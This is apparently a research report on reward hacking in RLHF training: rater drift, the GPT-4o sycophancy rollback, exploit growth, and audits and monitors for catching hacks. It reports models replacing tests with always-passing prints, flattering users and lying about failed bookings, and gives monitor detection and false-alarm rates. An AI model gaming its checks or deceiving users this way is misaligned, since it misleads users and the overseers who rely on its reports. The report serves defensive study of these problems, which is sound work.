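The team missed this partly because labels went straight into training. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and the model could already have trained on a poor rater's labels by the time the team identified that rater. The team recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains, which leaves time to check each batch.

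A programming error in the same project suggests that raters do apply a clear rule. The guidelines told them to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the reward model evidently learned this rule well. When the error flipped the sign of the reward, the language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt.

### Do instructions change judgements?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, compared three ways of labelling by having the same annotators label three similar sets of response pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, both generated by a language model, and 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and language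 models. The guidance therefore added less than the tools did. The study measured the reward model's general quality, so it doesn't show whether new instructions would stop raters from rewarding a particular exploit.

Written rules also don't make everyone judge alike. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts using the written instructions from published studies. They agreed with the studies' human coders less than language models did, on both reliable and unreliable tasks.

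Discussion may work better than written guidelines. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Ordinary raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time. But both discussion and guidelines can spread one person's mistake to the whole group. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases in crowdsourced data begin in the instructions that dataset creators write. If every good example in a guideline is long, raters may learn to prefer long responses.

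### Two decades of search guidelines

Google has more than 10,000 people rate search results using a public manual of over 170 pages. It revises the manual when it finds a problem in search, when raters struggle with a concept, or when the language could be clearer. In 2017, for instance, it added examples of misleading pages and hoaxes, and in 2020 it explained when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful. Google says it tests every change and lists changes in a log at the end of the manual.

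Search Engine Roundtable, a trade outlet, lists revisions to Google's search quality rating guidelines going back to 2018, and Search Engine Land's *Change log* covers one from September 2019. Most published versions have come three months to a year apart. These dates probably understate how often Google changes its rules, because Google wrote in *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) that the public document would not reflect every change.

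Search raters measure whether a planned change to the search engine improves its results. They don't directly affect rankings, so a revised rule can apply from the next test. A developer who trains a reward model also has to deal with the labels that raters produced under the old rule.

### Choosing and testing raters

OpenAI selected raters for its InstructGPT models partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate requests. The cutoff was about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking. About 40 contractors produced the data. OpenAI answered their questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that proved confusing.

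OpenAI told the raters who labelled the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but told the final evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The policy was therefore trained with a reward model that had learned different priorities from those the final evaluators applied.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave candidate raters four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, used a shorter test in which candidates had to get at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons right. Fifty people took it and 16 joined the project. Someone guessing would pass such a test about 1% of the time, but someone who gets only 80% of easy comparisons right would pass 38% of the time.

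Skipping the test can cost more than running it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), having to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate.

Known-answer items are a way to keep testing raters after they start work. Easy items catch inattentive raters, but a careful rater can pass them all and still fall for an exploit. Testing for the exploit requires items that contain it, such as a padded reply paired with a shorter one that gives the same information.

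If each rater sees ten such items, a rater who chooses correctly only 60% of the time still gets at least eight right about one time in six, so ten items give little information about any one rater. But across 100 raters, the same items measure average accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether a new guideline has worked.

These items assume that the developer's answer is right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this as treating raters as an extension of the designers' judgement, rather than treating their ratings as evidence or as having authority of their own. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and deciding the raters' role for each. A rater who accepts a false claim has made a mistake, but one who prefers a warmer tone may simply disagree with the developer.

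### Fatigue, drift and hidden use of language models

Raters can change while the guidelines stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows annotators through sessions of 200 images and ten attention checks. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Two others passed the attention checks even though their accuracy also varied during the session. The researchers picked these three because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

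Longer projects have similar problems. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators increasingly repeated the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, though the trend was weak for one annotator. Agreement among the three fell most steeply in those batches.

A developer can measure raters' consistency by secretly repeating items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of irritating phrasing in research papers, did this with two annotators, who kept their original labels on 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. If the researchers had changed the guidelines between those batches, the new guidelines would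 have seemed to cause the increase. A fair test therefore has to run the old and new guidelines at the same time.

Removing inconsistent raters can change what the labels mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out. In the 2020 summarisation work, leaving out raters who agreed less with others did not help. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the number of labels required.

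Some raters may be using language models to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. The rate may be lower for preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, but long technical comparisons could still tempt raters to use a model. If they do, phrases that fool model judges can also win approval in labels meant to reflect human judgment. Easy attention checks would miss this, because a language model can pass them.

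### Would fresh raters help?

Replacing raters can remove habits they formed on the job, such as checking mainly for copied sentences, and new raters haven't grown used to the exploit. But if the exploit works because most people like longer or more flattering answers, new raters will reward it too.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project split its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups it had trained on and 50% for guessing. This is useful for a model meant to please many people, but it suggests that rotating similar raters would leave most shared biases in place.

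A different kind of rater may be a better choice. Meta found that the choice of annotation supplier could markedly change model performance, and specialists can recognise errors that ordinary raters miss. Before replacing anyone, the developer can give a few hundred disputed pairs to a small group of new raters and to specialists. If the old raters favour the exploit in 60% of pairs and the new raters in 58%, rotation will probably achieve little. If the specialists favour it in 10%, the developer should pay for specialists or give the raters the information that specialists use.

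### Help for raters

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code for raters. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, though they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

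The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". A developer could therefore use critics to recheck old labels as well as to help raters with new ones. However, a policy trained on labels from raters working with critics will earn reward for any error that both miss.

Another approach is to train the policy to write answers that people can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a tension between solving grade-school math problems well and writing solutions that are easy to follow, and proposed a way to reduce it. The paper leaves tasks with few or no known answers, where human raters are most needed, to future work.

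Giving raters more time is simpler, but it is unclear how much this helps against an exploit that a policy has learned. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had short time limits, and longer ones might have reduced their errors.

### How many new labels does a change need?

Meta collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta added annotators and they became faster with practice. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a positive or descriptive writing style, so a new team could probably collect enough labels for a simple change in about a week.

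Later labels can contain less information. As Llama 2 improved, raters increasingly described the better of two answers as only negligibly better. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time on these near-ties. Length or flattery can sway raters when two answers are nearly tied, so guidelines on both matter more as the policy improves.

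The old labels also dilute the effect of the new guideline. Suppose raters preferred a padded reply to a concise one in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, but prefer it in only 20% under the new guideline. If the developer adds 5,000 new comparisons to the old ones, the padded reply is still preferred in 47% of the combined data, and the fitted reward for the concise reply is only 0.13 higher. Training on the new comparisons alone would make it 1.39 higher.

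This complicates Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all past data works best, since their gold model's standards never changed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained reward models on all the available preference data in each of six rounds, but used only the latest batches for DPO. After a guideline change, a developer could keep the old data but remove or relabel the affected comparisons. At five minutes each, relabelling 10,000 comparisons would take about 833 hours, or 21 hours for each of 40 raters.

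### A guideline change from start to finish

For example, a chat model's replies might be getting longer while raters keep preferring the longer ones. None of these projects timed a full revision, so the times below are rough estimates.

1. Notice. This could take weeks. The reward model's rising score gives no warning, but the average length of replies might. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered that label quality had dropped only after a training run had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop training, much as workers can stop a Toyota production line.
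2. Diagnose. Experts relabel a few hundred pairs in which one reply is padded, which takes a few days. If they rarely choose the padded replies but raters often do, the developer checks what the guidelines say about length and asks raters to explain their choices.
3. Repair. The developer writes a rule with examples, including some in which the longer reply deserves to win, so that raters don't begin to punish thorough answers. Half the raters then use the new version while the other half use the old one. With 400 judgements from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a drop from 60% to 40% would be clear. Writing and testing the rule might take a week, and retraining the raters and collecting 5,000 labels another week or two.
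4. Check. The new reward model should score padded replies lower and still reward long replies that need their length. Testing this on expert-labelled pairs takes minutes, but a trial policy run takes a day or more.
5. Redeploy. This stage is the same as for any retrained reward model, including a possible rollback of the policy.

A correction would therefore arrive about three or four weeks after someone notices the problem, about as long as Beam's entire reinforcement learning run. That would probably be too late for such a run, but labels made under the revised guideline could still help train the next model.

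## What does the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025 show?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly suggested opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential.

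OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as it restored the old version, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated for the New York Times, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds details and differs from OpenAI's account on one important point.

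### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

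This was quick compared with the weeks that a change to rater guidelines can take, but neither step refreshed a reward source. The new prompt changed the model's instructions, and the rollback replaced one finished model with an older one, whereas rolling back a training run would also mean resuming training from the older version. OpenAI still had to correct whatever had rewarded flattery. The refresh time also began before 24 April, since the model must have picked up the behaviour in training. OpenAI's two posts don't say when that happened.

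### What had changed in training

To build an update, OpenAI's engineers try many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. The model first learns from examples of good responses, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

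The April update changed several things, including the use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not explain what that signal was.

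Changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training starts to favour it. This example is consistent with OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually.

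Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an attractive reward source because they are free and plentiful, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they differ from paid raters' comparisons in ways that matter for sycophancy. Users rate responses to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. Users also rate advice long before they know whether it was good, like the simulated shoppers who rated an assistant before seeing what they had bought.

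Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already trained models on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained model of 8 billion parameters and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, they trained the policy on the conversations that the simulated users rated highest or lowest. Within a few rounds, the policy was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling customers that failed ticket bookings had gone through.

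In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the policy usually knows nothing about them. A chatbot with memory does have this kind of information about its users. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The experiment also had rewards for bad behaviour built in, so it shows how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change a model, but much less about how it changed GPT-4o.

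### What the checks found

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause, so they had little bearing on flattery.
- In A/B tests, which give a new model to a small group of users and compare the results with the current one, people seemed to like the update. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return daily.
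- Expert testers who talked with the model at length reported that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the checks that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

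OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before the release and needed only to act on it. The company launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

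The A/B tests were a poor check on the update because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so shared any bias in the reward the model had just trained on. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. A larger test would not have revealed the problem, just as more held-out comparisons from the same raters would not.

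OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to let volunteers try some models early.

### Three explanations

The policy may have learned, with further training, to exploit a reward source that had worked well enough until then. Some evidence supports this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, so the problem at least partly predated the April release. OpenAI's first post also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training. However, the company changed the mix of rewards just before the problem became severe, and it hasn't published training curves that could show whether the model's behavior gradually worsened under a fixed reward.

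A second possibility, and the best-supported explanation of the behaviour itself, is that the new reward source introduced the exploit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

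All of this evidence comes from OpenAI or its staff, though, and the company changed several things at once. It called its view an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI has not reported training the same update without the thumbs reward, which it would need to do to isolate that reward's effect. Earlier versions were already sycophantic, so the new reward probably amplified an existing tendency.

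The reward may not have been new. The second post calls it "additional", while the first implies that OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a blog post about OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used the ratings before in some other form, or with less weight. Adding the ratings or giving them more weight would have shifted the reward mix in the same direction.

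The third explanation, that evaluation failed, has the strongest support, because OpenAI admits that it had no sycophancy test and overruled its testers. But this failure explains only why the model reached the public. A good test would have stopped the release, but OpenAI would still have had to fix the faulty reward mix.

### The slow repair

The fast fixes had limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's outputs less than further training does. The rollback restored a version from late March, one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it as the default because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

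OpenAI has published much less about how it changed the reward mix. It promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but its posts don't give the weight of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before or after the episode. According to the GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August, OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The card came out 15 weeks after the April rollout began, which is at best a rough upper limit on the repair time, since OpenAI may have had the new reward ready earlier and held it for the launch.

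The sycophancy score is a new reward source that pushes against the old ones, but the policy can exploit it too. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, objects that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing, though it accepts that less blatant flattery was a large improvement in the short term.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues offer some support for this worry. When they used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk customers out of booking. Their most harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests, so a good score may be weak evidence that a model trained on user feedback is harmless.

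Penalizing agreement can also make a model too resistant to correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models that defer less to users also tend to be less likely to revise their answers when they get good evidence. Developers therefore need to test whether a repaired model still revises its answers when it should.

User reactions remained a problem for OpenAI after the repair. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched, then restored it after users objected. Some users had found the new model cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. User signals also remained in the training of GPT-5's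 router, which picks the model that answers each request and learns partly from how often users switch models and which responses they prefer.

### Measurements before and after

The table compares GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5.

| Who measured | What they measured | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052, or 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering |
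| OpenAI | Share of sycophantic responses in early tests on real traffic | Baseline | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Undesirable behaviour per turn in ChatGPT, weighted by strength | About three times GPT-5's level | Still nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn |

None of these comparisons includes the version that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI's own baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, so the figures don't measure how much sycophancy the April update added or the rollback removed. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score. If the same grader produced the test scores, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning what that grader rewards, though the tests on real traffic suggest that sycophancy also fell.

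*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit independent of OpenAI. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas over 20 turns, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than GPT-4o, but it was still more likely to flatter than to push back. The audit covers only 56 conversations, and the two graders' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours.

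The results also depended on whether the researchers tested the model in ChatGPT or through the API, which software developers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API. Anthropic gave a similar warning when it tested OpenAI's models through the API. In GPT-5's API results, undesirable behaviour was about ten times as common as desirable behaviour in August, but desirable behaviour was far more common by early October.

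OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the reversal. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. A score for "GPT-5" may therefore come from a version that users no longer have.

No single test captures sycophancy. *Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument, mirrors the user's opinions, favours ideas because the user proposed them, and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on these tests are only weakly related, so a developer who adds only one of them to the release process could miss the other three problems.

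*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more points in favour of their position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, averaged together, were more sycophantic than 64.8% of the models. This combined figure can't show whether GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

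## Should reward sources be updated on a schedule or when an alarm is raised?

OpenAI discovered how sycophantic its April 2025 update was only after releasing it. To catch an exploit during training, a developer can check the policy's outputs at fixed intervals, wait for a monitor to raise an alarm, or do both. The best choice depends mainly on how fast exploits spread.

### How suddenly hacking appears

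*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave an early account of abrupt reward hacking. The researchers trained policies for traffic control, pandemic response, blood sugar control and an Atari game, using nine flawed rewards. With four of them, behaviour changed sharply once the policies passed a certain size. One traffic task rewarded the average speed of all cars on a highway. Small policies let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the others slightly. Larger policies stopped the merging car, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck.

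Pan and colleagues called these changes phase transitions. They found them by comparing models of different sizes, so their results don't show how quickly hacking spreads within one training run, but more recent experiments do.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that runs the tests. From the first step, the models rewrote it in many attempts, but their own code usually failed the new tests. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems. Then they began replacing the tests with print statements that always pass, and this exploit soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeats. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen hacking decline shortly before it returned.

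The models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them without returning to hacking. When they capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, lower caps brought hacking back sooner.

Hacking can also rise sharply late in training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known loopholes. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Over the last sixty steps, the hacking rate rose to about 65%.

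The onset of reward hacking is hard to predict from the starting policy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps. Making more attempts per problem led to earlier onset, because a rare exploit had more chances to turn up. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier onset, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems, where honest solutions are scarce, at the end.

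Hacking doesn't always spread quickly during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Hacking did take over in the Qwen models that Deng and colleagues trained. One difference is that each of their two problem sets had a single loophole that worked on every problem, so every successful hack could reinforce the same trick, whereas EleutherAI spread 26 kinds of exploit over about 750 problems.

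### A model of exploit growth

Steady growth can look sudden. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of using an exploit by a constant factor, here e^0.05, or about 1.05. The odds are the share of attempts that use the exploit divided by the share that don't. After t steps,

odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(0.05t)

An exploit that starts in 0.1% of attempts reaches 1% after about 46 steps, 9% after 92 and 50% after 138. Its odds grow tenfold every 46 steps, but the change would be noticeable on a graph only in the last 46.

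| Step | Share of attempts using the exploit | Chance that 200 samples include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 46 | 1% | 87% |
| 66 | 3% | over 99% |
| 146 | 60% | over 99% |

An audit of 200 samples at step 46 has an 87% chance of finding at least one use of the exploit. If the repair arrives 20 steps later, about 3% of attempts use the exploit by then, compared with about 60% if it arrives 100 steps later.

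Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides data for checking the assumption of constant growth. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table's last column converts the results into the formula's exponent, which is 0.05 in the model above.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it | Implied growth per step |
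|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

Growth was slower for the rarer words, so the growth rate isn't constant. Each step used 128 attempts, and at the starting rate for "Tuesday", fewer than one step in five would include the word. Training can't reinforce the word in steps where it doesn't appear. Real exploits may therefore stay rare for longer than the model predicts and then rise more steeply. In a separate experiment, the share of "silver" went from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps.

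These growth rates come from a tiny model and a very simple exploit. Growth could be much slower or faster in a large training run, so a developer should plan for a range of rates.

### Fixed intervals, alarms or both

A developer could catch an exploit with a scheduled audit or an alarm. In the audit, people would read 200 recent outputs every 50 or 100 steps and recognise any exploit they saw. With the alarm, software would check every output and alert the developer when it flagged unusually many.

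Software makes more mistakes than this idealised reader. The commands-only monitor in *Terminal Wrench* detects 44% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. In a training run with 256 attempts per step, it would flag about 13 attempts per step if all were honest, and about 23 if a tenth were hacks. An alarm set to go off at 24 flags would go off falsely about once in 400 steps. If hacking grew slowly, the alarm would usually go off before hacks reached 10% of attempts.

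The next table shows the share of attempts using the exploit when the repair takes effect. It cautiously assumes that the alarm goes off when 10% of attempts use the exploit. It also assumes that the exploit reaches 0.1% of attempts just after an audit and that each repair takes 20 steps.

| Method | Growth of 0.05 per step | Growth of 0.23 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every 100 steps | 29% | over 99% |
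| Audit every 50 steps | 3%, or 29% if the first audit misses it | over 99% |
| Alarm, training continues during the repair | 23% | 92% |
| Alarm, training pauses | 10% | about 10% |
| Audit every 50 steps, plus alarm and pause | 3%, or 10% if the audit misses it | about 10% |

Frequent audits work best against the slow exploit because a careful reader can find it when its rate is only 1%, long before it stands out from the monitor's false flags. The first audit misses it 9% of the time. Audits come too late to catch the fast exploit. An alarm goes off in time, but hacking takes over during the 20 steps of repair unless training stops. The developer therefore needs both frequent audits and an alarm that can pause the run.

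OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for dangerous behaviour by its agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. OpenAI introduced these tools after the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer could apply the same rule to reward hacking.

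If each step takes an hour, one false alarm in 400 steps is about one every 17 days. If each false alarm stops training for a day, the developer loses about 6% of the run. Frequent false alarms may also make reviewers too quick to dismiss real ones, as some at Anthropic did. Counting flags over ten steps instead of one would let the developer detect a lower hacking rate without more false alarms. Over ten steps, the monitor would usually flag about 128 honest attempts, give or take 11, and a hacking rate of 4% would add about 40 more flags.

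Missed detections are harder to fix, since a monitor can't flag a kind of hack it doesn't recognise. Human audits can catch those hacks, but auditing about 200 outputs at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

A developer could concentrate audits on the riskiest part of a run. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns how hacking spreads from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicts the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Using the simulator to choose the order of training problems delayed onset by 97% on average, which would give a developer almost twice as long to find and repair the exploit. But the simulator needs past runs with labelled hacks, so it can't predict when an unknown exploit will appear.

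Some updates belong on a schedule even if nobody has found an exploit. A reward model loses accuracy as the policy's outputs change, and human labels take days or weeks to collect, so waiting for an alarm before ordering them delays the update. This is a good reason to collect labels weekly, as Anthropic did in 2022, and to use alarms for problems that appear between rounds.

### What can raise the alarm

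The reward itself is the easiest signal to monitor. In the Cooper experiment, the frozen reward model's average score jumped near step 120, which was a clear signal. Most exploits are less obvious. If a policy legitimately solves 40% of its tasks and starts using an exploit in 10% of its attempts, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.46, which could easily be ordinary progress.

High reward is also weak evidence that an output is a hack. AUROC, a common measure of detectors, is the chance that a detector scores a random hack above a random honest output, so 50% is no better than guessing. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 58–79% for detectors based on the reward alone and 86–91% for its own method, which examines the features behind the reward.

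Comparing the reward with a measure that training doesn't use is more informative. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy that learned to search for information and answer questions. It earned points for searching, citing sources and following a format, whether or not its answer was right. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers later doubled the maximum length, but the collapse recurred because the problem was how the reward added up its parts. They say the two measures diverged permanently at step 1,302, but their timeline already marks step 1,000 as hacking, so even with a held-out measure it can be hard to say when hacking began.

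Other statistics can reveal an exploit indirectly. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" was 20 percentage points higher and the share containing "seven" was 12 points higher, because the model was writing a different kind of story. The company also found that the hidden reward varied most within a group of attempts almost exactly when hacking took over. That signal comes too late to be much use, because the variance of any yes-or-no feature is greatest when half the attempts have it.

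A reward model's internal representation can provide a warning too. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They then measured how far each new answer lay from the answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning:

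D² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

Here h is the new answer's list of numbers, m is the average list for the earlier answers, and S describes how much those answers vary in each direction. An answer counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie at least as far from m, assuming ordinary answers follow a normal distribution. The developer tracks the share of outliers during training and can stop training when it rises. Among 1,000 ordinary answers, about 10 would be outliers, give or take 3, so even a rise to 2% would stand out.

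Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. However, they used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked, so the results give little evidence about exploits that GPT-4 can't recognise. Mild flattery might also be too similar to an ordinary answer to appear as an outlier. Pan and colleagues tried a related approach in 2022, measuring how far a policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy. Every version of their detector scored below 60% on at least one task, which is close to guessing.

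Signals from inside the policy may come earlier. Beigi, Jin and Huang showed saved versions of their coding model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without being correct. The model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and finally at explaining exploits. These improvements came before hacking became frequent, and the scores predicted later hacking even when the current rate was low. Developers could repeat these questions every few dozen steps, but it isn't yet known whether this works for loopholes they don't already know about.

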